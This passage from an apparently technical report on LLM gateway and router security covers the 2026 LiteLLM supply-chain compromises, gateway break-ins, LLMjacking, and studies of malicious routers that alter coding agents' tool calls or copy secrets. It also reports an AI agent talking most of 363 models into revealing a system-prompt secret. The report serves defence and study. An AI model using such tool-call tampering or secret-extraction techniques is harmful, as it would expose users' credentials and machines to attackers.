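Decoys hold nothing real, so evidence of actual losses has to come from victims and the companies that investigate for them. The largest published case, in March 2026, started with a compromised security scanner.

### The LiteLLM packages of March 2026

Trivy is an open-source program from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. On March 19, 2026, a criminal group called TeamPCP used one of the project's service accounts to publish a malicious version. According to BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, the group also redirected 75 of the 76 version labels on the component that runs Trivy in GitHub builds. Builds that specified an older version by one of those labels therefore got malicious code instead.

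LiteLLM ran the scanner Trivy in its build pipeline, the servers that test, package and publish its software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) give three reasons why this was so damaging: all steps shared one environment, the credentials for publishing releases were permanent and stored in environment variables, and the pipeline didn't fix the version of Trivy it installed. The malicious scanner could therefore read the publishing credentials, including the token for PyPI, the main public registry of Python packages.

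On March 24, the attackers used that token to upload two versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, bypassing the pipeline: 1.82.7 at 10:39 UTC and 1.82.8 at 10:52. *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* (Willison, 2026) explains that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the code.

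The malware collected SSH keys (which give access to other machines), cloud credentials, database passwords, command histories and cryptocurrency wallets. According to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) circulated to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*, it also requested cloud credentials from metadata services and tried to retrieve secrets from AWS Secrets Manager. Moving a provider key from an environment variable to a secret store would therefore not have protected it if the infected machine had permission to read the store. On Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many machines, the malware tried to read every secret in the cluster and install a back door on each machine. It then encrypted what it had found and sent it to an address that imitated LiteLLM's.

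A bug in the malware exposed the theft, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for much longer. An engineer at the research company FutureSearch was using the Cursor coding agent with a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, and the plugin installed version 1.82.8. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) describes what followed. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the same file and started another, until the machine ran out of memory and crashed. The engineer traced the crash to LiteLLM with help from Claude Code and reported it. Hundreds of automated accounts then flooded the public discussion on GitHub, and someone using the project owner's account closed it.

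Like that engineer, many people could have installed LiteLLM without choosing it. Daniel Hnyk found 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, 88% of which allowed the malicious versions to be installed (summarised in Willison, 2026, *LiteLLM Hack*). SOCRadar lists MLflow and several tools for building agents among these packages. Operators who ran LiteLLM's official container image were not affected, because the image used fixed versions of its components and didn't install LiteLLM from PyPI.

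TeamPCP used the same method elsewhere. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign from Trivy to a self-spreading program on the npm registry, then to the security company Checkmarx, then to LiteLLM and, three days later, the communications package Telnyx. Fortune (2026) linked a security incident at the AI startup Mercor to the campaign and reported that the group planned to work with extortion gangs. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that in August Australian police charged two men from the Perth area with a combined 14 offences. Police allege that both were principal members of the group.

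### How long the packages were available and how many organisations they reached

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the packages were available for about 40 minutes. Hnyk counted 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. But PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because PyPI imposed the quarantine. PyPI also received its first malware report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, so a 40-minute window would have ended before anyone reported the problem. Integrity360 puts the quarantine at 13:38 UTC, about three hours after the first upload and 27 minutes later than PyPI's figures imply. Hnyk's download count works out at about 1,020 a minute and PyPI's at about 780, so Hnyk's probably covers only part of the period.

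The difference matters to anyone deciding whether to replace their keys. A company that installed LiteLLM at noon UTC would have seemed safe under the 40-minute account but was well inside PyPI's window. LiteLLM was more cautious in its notice's instructions than in the summary, and told everyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 to check.

The number of victims is less certain. In August, the security company CloudSEK estimated that the attack had affected 2,500 organisations and more than 430,000 build pipelines. SC Media's *LiteLLM supply chain attack impacted over 2,500 organizations* (2026) notes that these figures are reconstructed exposure and need independent verification. News reports varied in how much of that caution they kept. Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, writes in the article body that the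 releases "may have" exposed credentials, while Krebs on Security (2026) reports that the attack harvested secrets from more than 2,500 organisations.

The estimate also seems to cover more than LiteLLM. SOCRadar describes the hours the LiteLLM packages spent on PyPI as the last stage of a five-day collection that began with Trivy. That would explain why the estimate includes 430,000 pipelines when the packages had only 119,000 recorded downloads. Some of the organisations may have lost secrets to the malicious scanner without installing LiteLLM. Otto (2026), in *Two alleged TeamPCP members arrested and charged*, reports more than 1,000 compromised organisations for TeamPCP's attacks as a whole. This figure is smaller than the estimate even though it covers the whole campaign, so the two must count different things. Otto's figure probably counts confirmed break-ins, while the estimate counts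 possible exposure.

Based on CloudSEK's estimate, the campaign's malware could have reached secrets at about 2,500 organisations over five days. The estimate does not show that each organisation lost a working key or that thieves used what they took.

### October's official malicious release

After March, LiteLLM separated the steps of its pipeline, began replacing permanent publishing credentials with temporary ones, and signed its container images so that customers could check their origin. Those changes protect against an outsider who uploads a package with a stolen token, but in October the intruder who had used LiteLLM's unrevoked key took over the pipeline itself. LiteLLM acknowledges that its pipeline "built, signed and published" the malware, so a customer who checked the signature would presumably have found it valid.

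LiteLLM normally required an account tied to a physical device in its office to approve each release. That week it had relaxed the rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could start and approve a release between them. The intruder had stolen tokens from two engineers. Wang points out that the organisation owner's token, which the intruder also had, would have been enough to remove the rule.

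The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) gives a timeline of the attack. Version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at 11:39 UTC on October 21, and the container images followed at 11:46. An outside researcher reported the attack at 12:06, and PyPI blocked the package at 13:23. The images stayed up until 14:20, partly because it was early morning in California and LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

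The official container image had protected operators in March, but in October the image tagged "latest" contained the malware. Any gateway that rebuilt itself from that tag during those two and a half hours would have installed the malware. LiteLLM reported that enterprise customers on its private release were not affected.

This malware was also better suited to gateways. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that it ran at every Python start, like the malware in March. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that it took provider keys from the gateway's database as well as from the environment. Inside LiteLLM's own systems, the intruder searched mainly for keys to model providers, despite already having owner-level access to the source code of a widely used product. This suggests that model access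 is very valuable to thieves.

### Break-ins at running systems

In August 2026 Microsoft published the three investigations that led it to classify gateways as Tier-0. They covered the LiteLLM gateway, the document-search system RAGFlow, which calls models, and Kestra, which runs automated workflows. All three systems were reachable from the internet.

| System | Likely way in | Where the intruder found secrets | Other use of the machine |
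|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | Flaws that let an outsider run commands | The gateway's process environment, then its database | Cryptocurrency mining |
| RAGFlow | An unidentified flaw in the public application | The step in which users enter provider keys | None seen |
| Kestra | A flaw that bypassed the login | The environments of other containers on the machine | Cryptocurrency mining |

In the LiteLLM case, one stolen secret gave access to others. The environment contained provider keys, the gateway's administrator credential and the database login. The intruder used that login to copy a table of virtual keys and a table of each model's settings, which could include provider keys. Microsoft found that the intruder's program tried three tools for sending data out, in case the machine lacked one or a network rule blocked it. The program sent the database records in small pieces to a service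 that attackers use to receive signals from compromised machines. The intruder also removed other criminals' cryptocurrency miners before installing one. To keep access, the intruder added an SSH key to a service account, so stopping the miner or even patching the gateway would not have ended the intrusion.

In the RAGFlow case, someone made the server request an outside address several days before an intruder ran code on it, which gave the operator a chance to notice. The intruder then inserted a small program into the function that saves model settings. Whenever a user entered a provider key, the program sent the intruder a copy, along with the provider's name, the model and the address. It hid its errors so that the setup would still succeed, and it restarted whenever RAGFlow did. If the operator had replaced the provider keys without removing the program, the intruder would have received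 the new keys too.

Kestra's weakness was a connection to Docker, the software that manages containers on a machine. Through it, the intruder could list the other containers and read their environment variables, which can include cloud keys, database passwords and model keys. The intruder stored some of the collected data in Kestra's own storage and could have fetched it later through the application, without the server opening a new connection.

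Microsoft recommends a separate virtual key with a spending limit for each team, a secret store instead of environment variables, and a database that only the gateway can reach. It also advises operators to block outgoing traffic except to approved services, and to filter and log DNS lookups. Microsoft considers the best sign of an attack to be a gateway process that starts a command shell or a download tool, since forwarding model calls requires neither. Checking for this works even when the attack uses a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

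The security company Darktrace reported a similar case, in which an intruder used a gateway with access to Amazon Bedrock to mine cryptocurrency. Mining on an ordinary server earns little, while Bedrock access can be sold or used to run up a large bill. But mining is easy to automate on any machine, so an intruder may not know or care what the server does. High processor load on a gateway can be the first sign of a break-in that also exposed its model credentials. An operator who only deletes the miner could leave the intruder with those credentials.

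Keys can also leak without an intruder. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed a bug in its logging of results from some custom content filters. The log entries could include the header containing the caller's API key in readable form. Administrators with access to spending logs could see the key, as could anyone with access to the connected monitoring system. An organisation that protects its gateway's database carefully may still give dozens of engineers access to those logs.

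### LLMjacking from 2024 to 2026

The security company Sysdig coined the term "LLMjacking" in May 2024 to describe an attack in which thieves exploited a known flaw in a web application, stole its cloud credentials and used them to access models hosted by the cloud provider. Sysdig estimated that such a theft could cost the victim about $46,000 a day. The attackers also had software that could let other people use many stolen accounts without seeing the credentials, so they were in effect running a gateway with stolen provider keys.

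This had become an established trade by the time Google Cloud published its report on November 2, 2026. Google Cloud describes fraudulent charges of hundreds of thousands of dollars. Besides the cases of more than $100,000 in a day, the published figures include more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and a bill of nearly $1 million for one victim. Resellers offered access for about $60 a month.

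A reseller charging $60 a month would need almost 1,700 customers to take in each month what some victims were charged in a single day. The thief can sell access at a small fraction of its price because the victim pays for it. The thief therefore gains much less than the victim loses, and a theft that earns a few thousand dollars can still leave the victim with a ruinous bill.

Rapid calls and large bills need different defences. Half a million calls in eight hours is more than 17 a second. A rate limit of four calls a second at the provider would have held the total to about 115,000, and a sudden jump to that limit would be easy to spot. A bill of nearly $1 million probably takes time to build up. At $4,200 an hour, the rate used in the earlier cost example, it would take almost ten days. If the real rate was similar, the victim had no hard spending cap and nobody checking the account daily.

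The theft of $20 a day from a large company's budget may never appear in a report, and such thefts could be more typical than these cases. The rise from Sysdig's estimate to the later bills also doesn't show that the average theft became more expensive, because Sysdig calculated what a thief could spend with the models and limits of 2024, while the later figures are charges from some of the worst cases.

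### Which protections would have helped

The judgements in this table are inferences from the published accounts, because none of the investigators reran an attack with a protection in place. Each judgement assumes that the operator had set up the protection correctly before the attack.

| Incident | Would probably have stopped it | Would have limited it | Would have made little difference |
|---|---|---|---|
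| March packages | Fixed versions, or an allowlist that blocked the attackers' address | Short-lived credentials and separate keys for each team | Encrypting the gateway's database |
| October release | A delay before installing new releases, or the same kind of allowlist | Updating each team's gateway on a different day | Checking the release's signature |
| LiteLLM break-in | Keeping the gateway off the public internet | Strict outgoing rules that also cover DNS | A secret store that the gateway's identity can read freely |
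| RAGFlow break-in | Keeping the application off the public internet | Workload identity, which leaves fewer keys for users to enter | Encrypting keys after users enter them |
| Kestra break-in | Keeping the application off the public internet | Running it on a machine with no other team's containers | Encrypting a gateway's database |
| Darktrace's mining case | Possibly an allowlist that blocked the miner's connections | Few cloud rights for the gateway's identity | Budgets on virtual keys |
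| LLMjacking with a copied key | Accepting the key only from the gateway's address | A hard cap, a rate limit or a short lifetime | Network rules around the gateway |

For the two malicious releases, "stopped" means that the attacker would not have received the secrets. An allowlist would not have kept the malware off the machine, and in March the malware could still have spread through a Kubernetes cluster. Many of the infected machines were build servers and developers' laptops, which usually have open internet access because they download so much. An organisation that restricted only its gateway would have protected the provider keys there but not the copies on those machines.

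Encryption does badly in the table because in most of these incidents the attackers ran code where the keys were readable. Even envelope encryption, with its log and revocable permissions, doesn't stop a program that requests every key in its first minute. Encryption still helps against stolen backups and copied disks, but none of these incidents involved them.

Separation rarely stops an attack but often limits what the intruder can reach. If the compromised LiteLLM gateway had served only one of the four teams in the earlier twelve-pair example, the intruder would have reached three pairs instead of twelve. In the March and October incidents, separate gateways would have helped only if they hadn't all installed the new version on the same day.

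The most useful precaution against both malicious releases would have been a dependency cooldown, a setting PyPI recommends that makes the installer ignore any package published in the last few days. Both releases were removed within about two and a half hours, so a one-day delay would have avoided them. Cooldowns work only because other people install the package first and somebody notices a problem. If everyone waited three days, only the researchers who scan new packages could find the malware in time. Security fixes need an exception to the cooldown, because attackers have also exploited known gateway flaws.

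The last row of the table lists only limits set at the provider, because calls made with a copied provider key bypass the victim's gateway.

### Attacks that leave no report

Published cases are nearly all failures of defence, because a company whose firewall blocks an intruder's upload has no breach to report and may not know that anything happened. Readers can therefore learn little about how well protections work by counting the ones that victims lacked.

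Reports of gateway break-ins can't settle whether outgoing allowlists prevent them, because nobody has published the share of gateways that have one. Suppose investigators publish ten break-ins and none of the victims had an allowlist. If only 5% of all gateways have one, there is a 60% chance that ten randomly chosen victims would all lack one, even if allowlists did nothing. If half of all gateways had one, that chance would be about 1 in 1,000, and the same ten cases would be convincing evidence for allowlists.

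Reports also leave out thefts that nobody discovered. The March malware was found because it crashed a machine, and miners are noticed because they use so much computing power. A careful thief who reads prompts from a gateway's logs would cause neither symptom. The published cases may therefore overrepresent attackers who want computing power relative to those who want data. Victims and vendors also have reasons to report selectively, since victims want to limit lawsuits and embarrassment, and Microsoft, Darktrace and Sysdig sell products that detect the kinds of attack they describe.

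The March attack is a partial exception, because PyPI could count installations that avoided the malware as well as those that didn't. LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute. From the number of malicious downloads, PyPI estimated that 40% to 50% of installations weren't pinned to a specific version and took the newest one. The rest came from the same registry during the same hours, but their pinned versions kept the malware out. This is good evidence that pinning worked against this attack, and it is available only because PyPI records every download. No one keeps a comparable record of the connections that firewalls refuse or the stolen databases that thieves fail to decrypt.

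## Third-party routers: a field measurement and a hardware-based remedy

The protections described so far assume that an organisation runs its own gateway. If it uses a third-party router instead, the router's operator controls all of them. Incident reports are little help in judging how often operators abuse this position, because customers usually can't tell that an operator has copied their secrets. Liu and colleagues looked for abuse directly by sending a coding agent's traffic, with fake secrets in it, through 428 routers.

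### Four ways a router can attack its customers

The study sorts these attacks into four classes.

| Attack class | What the router does | Why the customer may not notice |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool call | Changes a command after the model has written it, for example so that a download comes from the attacker's site | The new command is in the right format |
| Substituted package | Replaces a package name in an install command with the name of a malicious package | The package comes from the usual public registry |
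| Conditional alteration | Changes commands only in certain circumstances, such as after a number of requests | A short test finds nothing |
| Silent collection of secrets | Copies passwords and keys from prompts, files and tool results | Nothing in the traffic changes |

A substituted package can do harm long after the session that installed it. According to Crosley's summary of the full paper, the package stays in the machine's package cache, where later sessions can pick it up.

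Routers that alter only some calls are hard to catch by testing. If a router altered one call in 1,000 at random, a test of 100 calls would miss it about 90% of the time. If it attacked only users whose agents run commands without asking, a test of any length would miss it unless the tester's agent also ran commands without asking.

### What the 428 routers did

The researchers bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify stores. They found the other 400, all free, in public online communities. They registered an account with each router and ran a coding agent through it in a sandbox. They executed every tool call the router returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent reviewed the suspicious cases. A router counted as malicious only if it had changed a tool call to use a command or package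 that an attacker controlled.

One paid router and eight free ones met that definition. Two of the free ones attacked only under certain conditions: one started after 50 requests, and the other targeted only projects written in Rust or Go, when the agent was running commands without approval. Somebody used canary AWS credentials after they had passed through 17 of the free routers. Someone also emptied a cryptocurrency wallet whose key the researchers had planted, which cost them less than $50.

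About 2% of the routers altered tool calls, and about 4% of the free ones led to misuse of AWS credentials. The paid sample is too small to show whether paid routers are safer. One malicious router among the 28 paid ones is consistent with a true rate from 0.1% to 18%, at 95% confidence. No paid router led to misuse of the AWS credentials, but if the paid rate were the same as the free one, a sample of 28 would contain no such router about 30% of the time.

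For these routers, both rates are minimums. Some routers may attack only under conditions the tests didn't include, and an operator who ignored AWS credentials but kept customers' source code wouldn't appear in the count. The rates are weak evidence about other kinds of router, because most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free routers. The study didn't cover routers for large companies or those that require an invitation.

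In a newer study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sent coding and setup requests through 20 commercial routers and found no malicious changes in 3,332 responses. This is compatible with the larger study's result, because the number of routers matters more here than the number of responses. At the larger study's 2% rate, a sample of 20 routers would include no malicious ones about 65% of the time. Wu and colleagues also sent isolated requests without secrets or a running agent, which might not have triggered a conditional attack.

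### Honest routers with unknown suppliers

An honest operator can also expose its customers if it buys capacity from someone else. Crosley describes a chain in which a Taobao reseller buys from a second reseller, which buys from OpenRouter, which calls the company that hosts the model. Liu and colleagues ran two experiments to test how easily a stranger's server or key becomes part of such a chain.

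In one experiment, the researchers leaked an OpenAI key in Chinese forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used the key to process 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the researchers saw the contents of more than seven Codex sessions. They couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had used the key. Even so, customers of resellers that run on stolen keys face an added risk, because the keys' owner may be able to read their prompts.

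In the other experiment, the researchers set up poorly secured routers at 20 domains and 20 internet addresses. These decoys drew more than 40,000 attempts at unauthorised access, and real users' calls soon began to pass through them. They handled about two billion tokens and received 99 different credentials from 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions (91%), the agent was running commands without asking the user. An attacker in the researchers' position could have sent those agents a malicious command without needing to disguise it. The researchers kept only totals and scrambled identifiers.

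### Why encryption doesn't reveal an altered response

TLS protects each hop only from outsiders, and the router is one end of the connection, so stricter forms of TLS don't help. A client that accepts only one particular certificate, for instance, confirms only that it has reached the router it chose.

The client also can't recognise an altered response by inspecting it, because it never sees the original. Sending the same prompt directly to the provider wouldn't show whether the response had been altered, since a model often answers the same prompt differently. Liu and colleagues built a test router that could carry out all four attacks and connected it to four agent programs, including Codex and Claude Code. None of the programs checked whether a response was the one the model had produced. Tool calls with substituted packages arrived in a usable format in 99.6% of cases, and other altered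 tool calls did so in every case. A permission prompt or a sandbox could still have stopped the agents from running some of them.

If the provider signed each response, the client could detect a router changing even one character of a command. The provider would compute the signature from the exact response and a private key, and the client would verify it with the matching public key. Liu and colleagues propose signing the model's name, the tool call and a random number from the client. The random number prevents a router from reusing an old response. They compare this with DKIM, the system that mail servers use to sign email.

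A router could remove the signature, so the client also has to know when to expect one. A draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would have each provider publish whether it signs every response, so that clients could treat a missing signature as a warning. The signature should also cover the request, because otherwise a router could change the prompt and return a genuinely signed answer to a different question. Guan (2026) proposes a signed record that links each response to the request as the client sent it.

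Signatures wouldn't protect secrets, though, because a router can copy them from the request before the provider has received anything to sign.

### Checks on the customer's machine

Until providers sign responses, customers can only check commands for themselves. The study tested two ways of doing so on synthetic examples.

| Check | Altered tool calls caught | Substituted packages caught | Conditional attacks caught | Harmless commands caught by mistake |
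|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist of download sites and packages | 100% | 100% | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Score for unusual commands | 89.0% | 50.0% | 50.9% | 6.7% |

The allowlist did well against attackers who didn't know about it, but it failed every time against attackers who knew about it and put their code on a permitted site or in a script already on the machine. Crosley also points out that an allowlist covering only websites would miss substituted packages, which come from a permitted registry.

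Despite its 89% figure, scoring would give a developer whose agent runs 300 commands a day about 20 false alarms. When the researchers adjusted the score to reduce the false-alarm rate to 1%, it caught only 43.5% of altered tool calls and almost no substituted packages. In tests on real coding tasks, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* found that four coding agents blocked none of the altered calls by default, and that adding an allowlist or a second model as reviewer stopped only some of them.

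The study also tried logging every request and response. The log blocks nothing, but after an incident it can show which sessions went through a bad router and which secrets to replace.

### How AEGIS keeps the operator out

AEGIS, a router by Xie and colleagues, prevents its operator from reading the traffic. It relies on an enclave, a region of a processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. An enclave can still run dishonest software, so the customer also needs to know which program is inside. When the enclave starts, the hardware computes a measurement, a short code that changes if any part of the program changes. In remote attestation, the hardware uses a key that traces back to the platform's maker to sign a statement that includes this measurement. The customer can compare the measurement with that of a program they have examined.

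The operator first publishes the program's source code and records each release in a public log. The customer, or a coding agent working for them, reads the code, builds the program and notes its measurement. Each session then works as follows:

1. The customer's agent sends its request to a small checking program on the same machine. The checking program sends the enclave a random number and asks for an attestation that includes this number and identifies the enclave's encryption certificate. If the signature, measurement, number or certificate is wrong, nothing leaves the customer's machine.
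2. If everything matches, the checking program encrypts the request so that only the enclave can read it. The operator's ordinary software carries the encrypted data without being able to open it.
3. The enclave passes the customer's virtual key to the operator's software. That software checks the key, chooses a provider account, and returns the provider key and the name of a destination.
4. The enclave looks up the name in its own fixed list and sends the request body there unchanged. The operator can't add an address to the list without changing the measurement.
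5. The enclave returns the response unchanged as it arrives. It reports the number of tokens, the status and the time taken to the operator's software, which handles billing.

Checking the enclave before sending the prompt is essential. With some earlier enclave gateways, customers could verify the attestation only after sending the prompt, when a dishonest operator would already have the text. AEGIS also protects each piece of the response as it arrives, because a coding agent may act on the beginning of a response before the rest has come in, and a signature at the end could be too late.

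Login, billing and the choice of account stay outside the enclave because the operator changes them often and they don't need the text. This keeps the trusted program small, and the customer doesn't have to review it again every time the operator changes a price.

### How AEGIS performed

All four attacks worked on an ordinary router, and AEGIS blocked all of them. This was expected, because the operator's software never has readable text to change or copy. Xie and colleagues therefore also tried to get around the enclave by naming a provider that wasn't on the list, redirecting a request to another server and replacing the enclave's certificate after the check, but these attempts failed too.

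They also give a mathematical proof, which defines secrecy as a guessing game. The operator picks two prompts that look the same from outside, with the same length and timing, and with responses that also match in length and timing. The client sends one of them at random, and the operator has to guess which. A blind guess is right half the time, and the operator's advantage is the distance from one half. The proof shows that:

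*advantage ≤ memory + execution + attestation + client link + provider link*

Each term on the right measures how well an attacker can break one part of the system: read the enclave's memory, make its program misbehave, forge an attestation, or break one of the two encrypted connections. If each of these is practically impossible, so is winning the game. But the proof assumes that the program leaks nothing, which a person or a coding agent must verify by reading the code.

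They need to read 851 lines of code. Using a broader count for both systems, Xie and colleagues found 1,236 lines in AEGIS and 10,434 in the closest open-source enclave gateway. The other gateway is larger partly because it translates requests and handles payments inside the enclave.

The researchers planted ten faults in the code to test whether coding agents could do the review. Codex found eight and Claude Code found all ten, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean version. Codex missed a mismatch in a destination's address and a fault that let the operator control the model named in a request. Both misses are serious because an operator could use such faults to send a prompt to the wrong place or change which model answers it. The test was also small, and it was fairly easy because a malicious programmer would probably hide a fault more carefully than the researchers did.

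AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a short request, compared with about a second for the model call itself. The same relay without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounted for about 2. AEGIS added 52 milliseconds to a one-megabyte request and 183 to a four-megabyte request. Opening a session added another 12 milliseconds. All 100 test requests to each of three real providers succeeded.

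### What AEGIS leaves open

The operator can still see the length and timing of each encrypted message. This can reveal a good deal because models send their answers in small pieces, and earlier researchers reconstructed text from the sizes of encrypted pieces. A router operator is better placed to do this than an outsider, since every response passes through its machine and it can collect training examples with its own accounts. Padding every piece to a standard size inside the enclave would hide the lengths, but the prototype doesn't do this.

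Xie and colleagues also exclude attacks on the hardware. Researchers have extracted secrets from other enclaves through side channels, physical traces of a computation such as its timing or use of shared memory. AEGIS runs on Amazon's enclave system, so its customers must trust Amazon's hardware and attestation key instead of the router's operator.

The design doesn't protect against a dishonest provider either. The provider still receives the prompt in readable form, and if the provider or its model produces a malicious command, the enclave will deliver it unchanged.

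Somebody also has to audit the code. A customer who accepts the published measurement without a review knows which program is running, but not whether it is safe. The 851 lines exclude the enclave toolkit and the underlying system image, which many projects share and which also need auditing.

AEGIS protects prompts and responses better than it protects provider keys. The operator's ordinary software stores those keys and passes them to the enclave for each call. If an organisation used AEGIS for its own gateway, an intruder on the server couldn't read prompts but could still steal the provider keys. Xie and colleagues suggest encrypting the keys so that only the enclave can decrypt them, but haven't built this.

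The organisation would also lose some of a gateway's usual functions. AEGIS doesn't convert requests between providers' formats, so it can switch to another account after a failure but not to a provider that needs a different format. Any content filter, prompt log or response cache would have to run either on the customer's own machines or inside the enclave, where it would add to the code that needs review.

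A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, so the design protects customers only if they refuse to use routers without it. *Toward Trustworthy LLM Router Ecosystems* argues that users, router operators and providers will adopt a defence only if it benefits them. It proposes adding existing safeguards in stages, each useful by itself, and demonstrates them in a prototype that works with LiteLLM.

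### Whether routers deliver the advertised model

A router operator can also cheat customers without attacking their machines, by charging for an expensive model and answering with a cheaper one. The response includes a model name, but the operator can set this to anything. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) formalised the problem and tested detection methods against operators who replaced only some answers or recognised standard tests.

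Auditors usually send the same questions to the router and to the official service, then compare the answers. *KBF* (Fang, Feng et al., 2026) uses questions about obscure facts at the edge of what the advertised model knows. That model tends to repeat its answer to such a question, even when the answer is wrong, while other models tend to answer differently. In tests with known models, this method caught all 155 substitutions with a plausible commercial motive and raised no false alarms in 16 cases without a substitution. Once the questions are ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, cheap enough to repeat often.

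*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) instead used a program that identifies a model from its style of response, and tested three resellers that don't disclose where their access comes from. The most recent audit, by Wu and colleagues in November 2026, compared accuracy on questions that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 can answer and cheaper models often can't. In the table, an offer is one model at one router.

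| Audit | Offers tested | Offers that didn't match the official model |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 24 | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 28 | 7 (25%) |
| Wu and colleagues, first round | 36 | 14 (39%) |
| Wu and colleagues, second round | 35 | 11 (31%) |

The percentages aren't estimates for the whole market, because the audits used different tests and different kinds of router. A mismatch also doesn't prove that the router used another model. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, four of the 11 offers that failed resembled a newer or larger model than the one advertised, which a reseller would have little financial reason to supply. In the same audit, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% on medical exam questions through Google but about 37% through each of the three resellers, although the program identified it as the right model every time. Hidden instructions or different settings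 might explain the drop, or the program might have missed a substitution.

Customers who only want working software may notice poor answers and stop using the service. Researchers have a harder problem, because the model that produced a published result may not be the one named in the paper. Zhang and colleagues found 17 of these undisclosed resale services used in 187 academic papers.

A router's price is a weak guide to whether it will have mismatches. In the first round by Wu and colleagues, seven of the ten routers that charged less than the official price had at least one mismatch, compared with two of the ten that charged the same or more. If price made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time.

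Results also changed within weeks. When the researchers repeated their tests 11 to 18 days later, six routers failed again, three no longer failed and two failed for the first time. One of those two charged the official price. Its version of GPT-6 Astra had matched the official one in the first round but scored 25 percentage points lower in the second. Some of its answers denied that recent events had happened, as an older model's might.

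Operators who replace only some answers are harder to catch. Wu and colleagues simulated a router that answered a quarter of GPT-6 Astra requests with the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, and their test detected this in only 4% of runs. When the router substituted half the requests, the test detected it in 78%. Fang and colleagues asked every group of questions twice, and report detecting substitution in 95% of simulated cases even when the router substituted as little as 15% of requests. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a test that also estimates which model the router used and how often.

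These tests mostly use separate questions, whereas an agent sends a long conversation. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) examines routers that switch models partway through a conversation. The new model can pick up the style of the one that wrote the earlier turns, which makes the switch harder to detect.

The bill can reveal other problems. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes GateScope, a tool that checks answers, response times and billing. Wu and colleagues found that five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same requests. For one question, the official service counted 36 tokens, while three routers counted about 4,400. The routers may have added hidden instructions or inflated the count. The researchers could check the account balance at only one of the five, and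 that router had charged them for the extra tokens.

Four routers also returned calls to a tool that the request had prohibited. They returned 30 such calls in the first round, 24 of them from one router, and none in the second. The researchers couldn't tell whether the routers or the services behind them were responsible. In either case, an agent should enforce its own tool permissions by refusing such calls.

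AEGIS would prevent some of this cheating. The operator couldn't change the model name in a request, add hidden instructions to the prompt or send the request to a destination that isn't on the enclave's list. But the operator would still write the bill, and the customer would still depend on the provider to run the model named in the request.

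## Experiments: agents that work without seeing the key

An agent can leak any key it can read, even if the gateway and the provider are honest. Credential injection prevents this by adding the key outside the agent's environment. But an attacker who hijacks the agent may not need to read the key, because the agent can still send requests to the service that adds it. *SUDP* (2026) proposes a protocol for letting agents use secrets. It aims to address both dangers by letting an agent trigger an operation its user has authorised without gaining authority it could reuse. Most experiments address either disclosure or misuse, and a defence that works well against one can do little against the other.

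### How a key reaches the model

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a key pasted into a chat enters the model's context and the conversation history, and that copies can end up in logs, long-term memory, generated code and error messages. These systems are mostly built to store and retrieve text, so a prompt injection weeks later can expose the key. The user should therefore revoke the key, not just delete the message.

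Keys also reach models without anyone pasting them. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17,022 skills from a public marketplace. Skills are add-on packages of instructions and code for agents. Debug logging accounted for 73.5% of the credential leaks. Program output goes back to the model, so a line that a developer added for testing can put a key into the model's context.

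Agents that hold API keys can publish them. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) reports 572 strings that looked like API keys in posts and comments by 101 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The researchers identified the strings only by pattern matching, so some may have been fake or expired.

### How often agents disclose secrets

Telling a model to keep a secret doesn't work reliably. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to talk each model into revealing the code, and succeeded with 296 (82%). The agent could try repeatedly and needed only one success, so a single request would succeed less often. The models might also be less likely to reveal a real provider key than a meaningless code.

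Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) tested a more realistic situation in *CredLeakBench*. They gave agents passwords and personal details for fictional accounts, then sent them links to real and fake versions of each site. In one setting, the user asked the agent to sign in; in the other, the agent only had to sort an inbox. The table covers five of the seven models.

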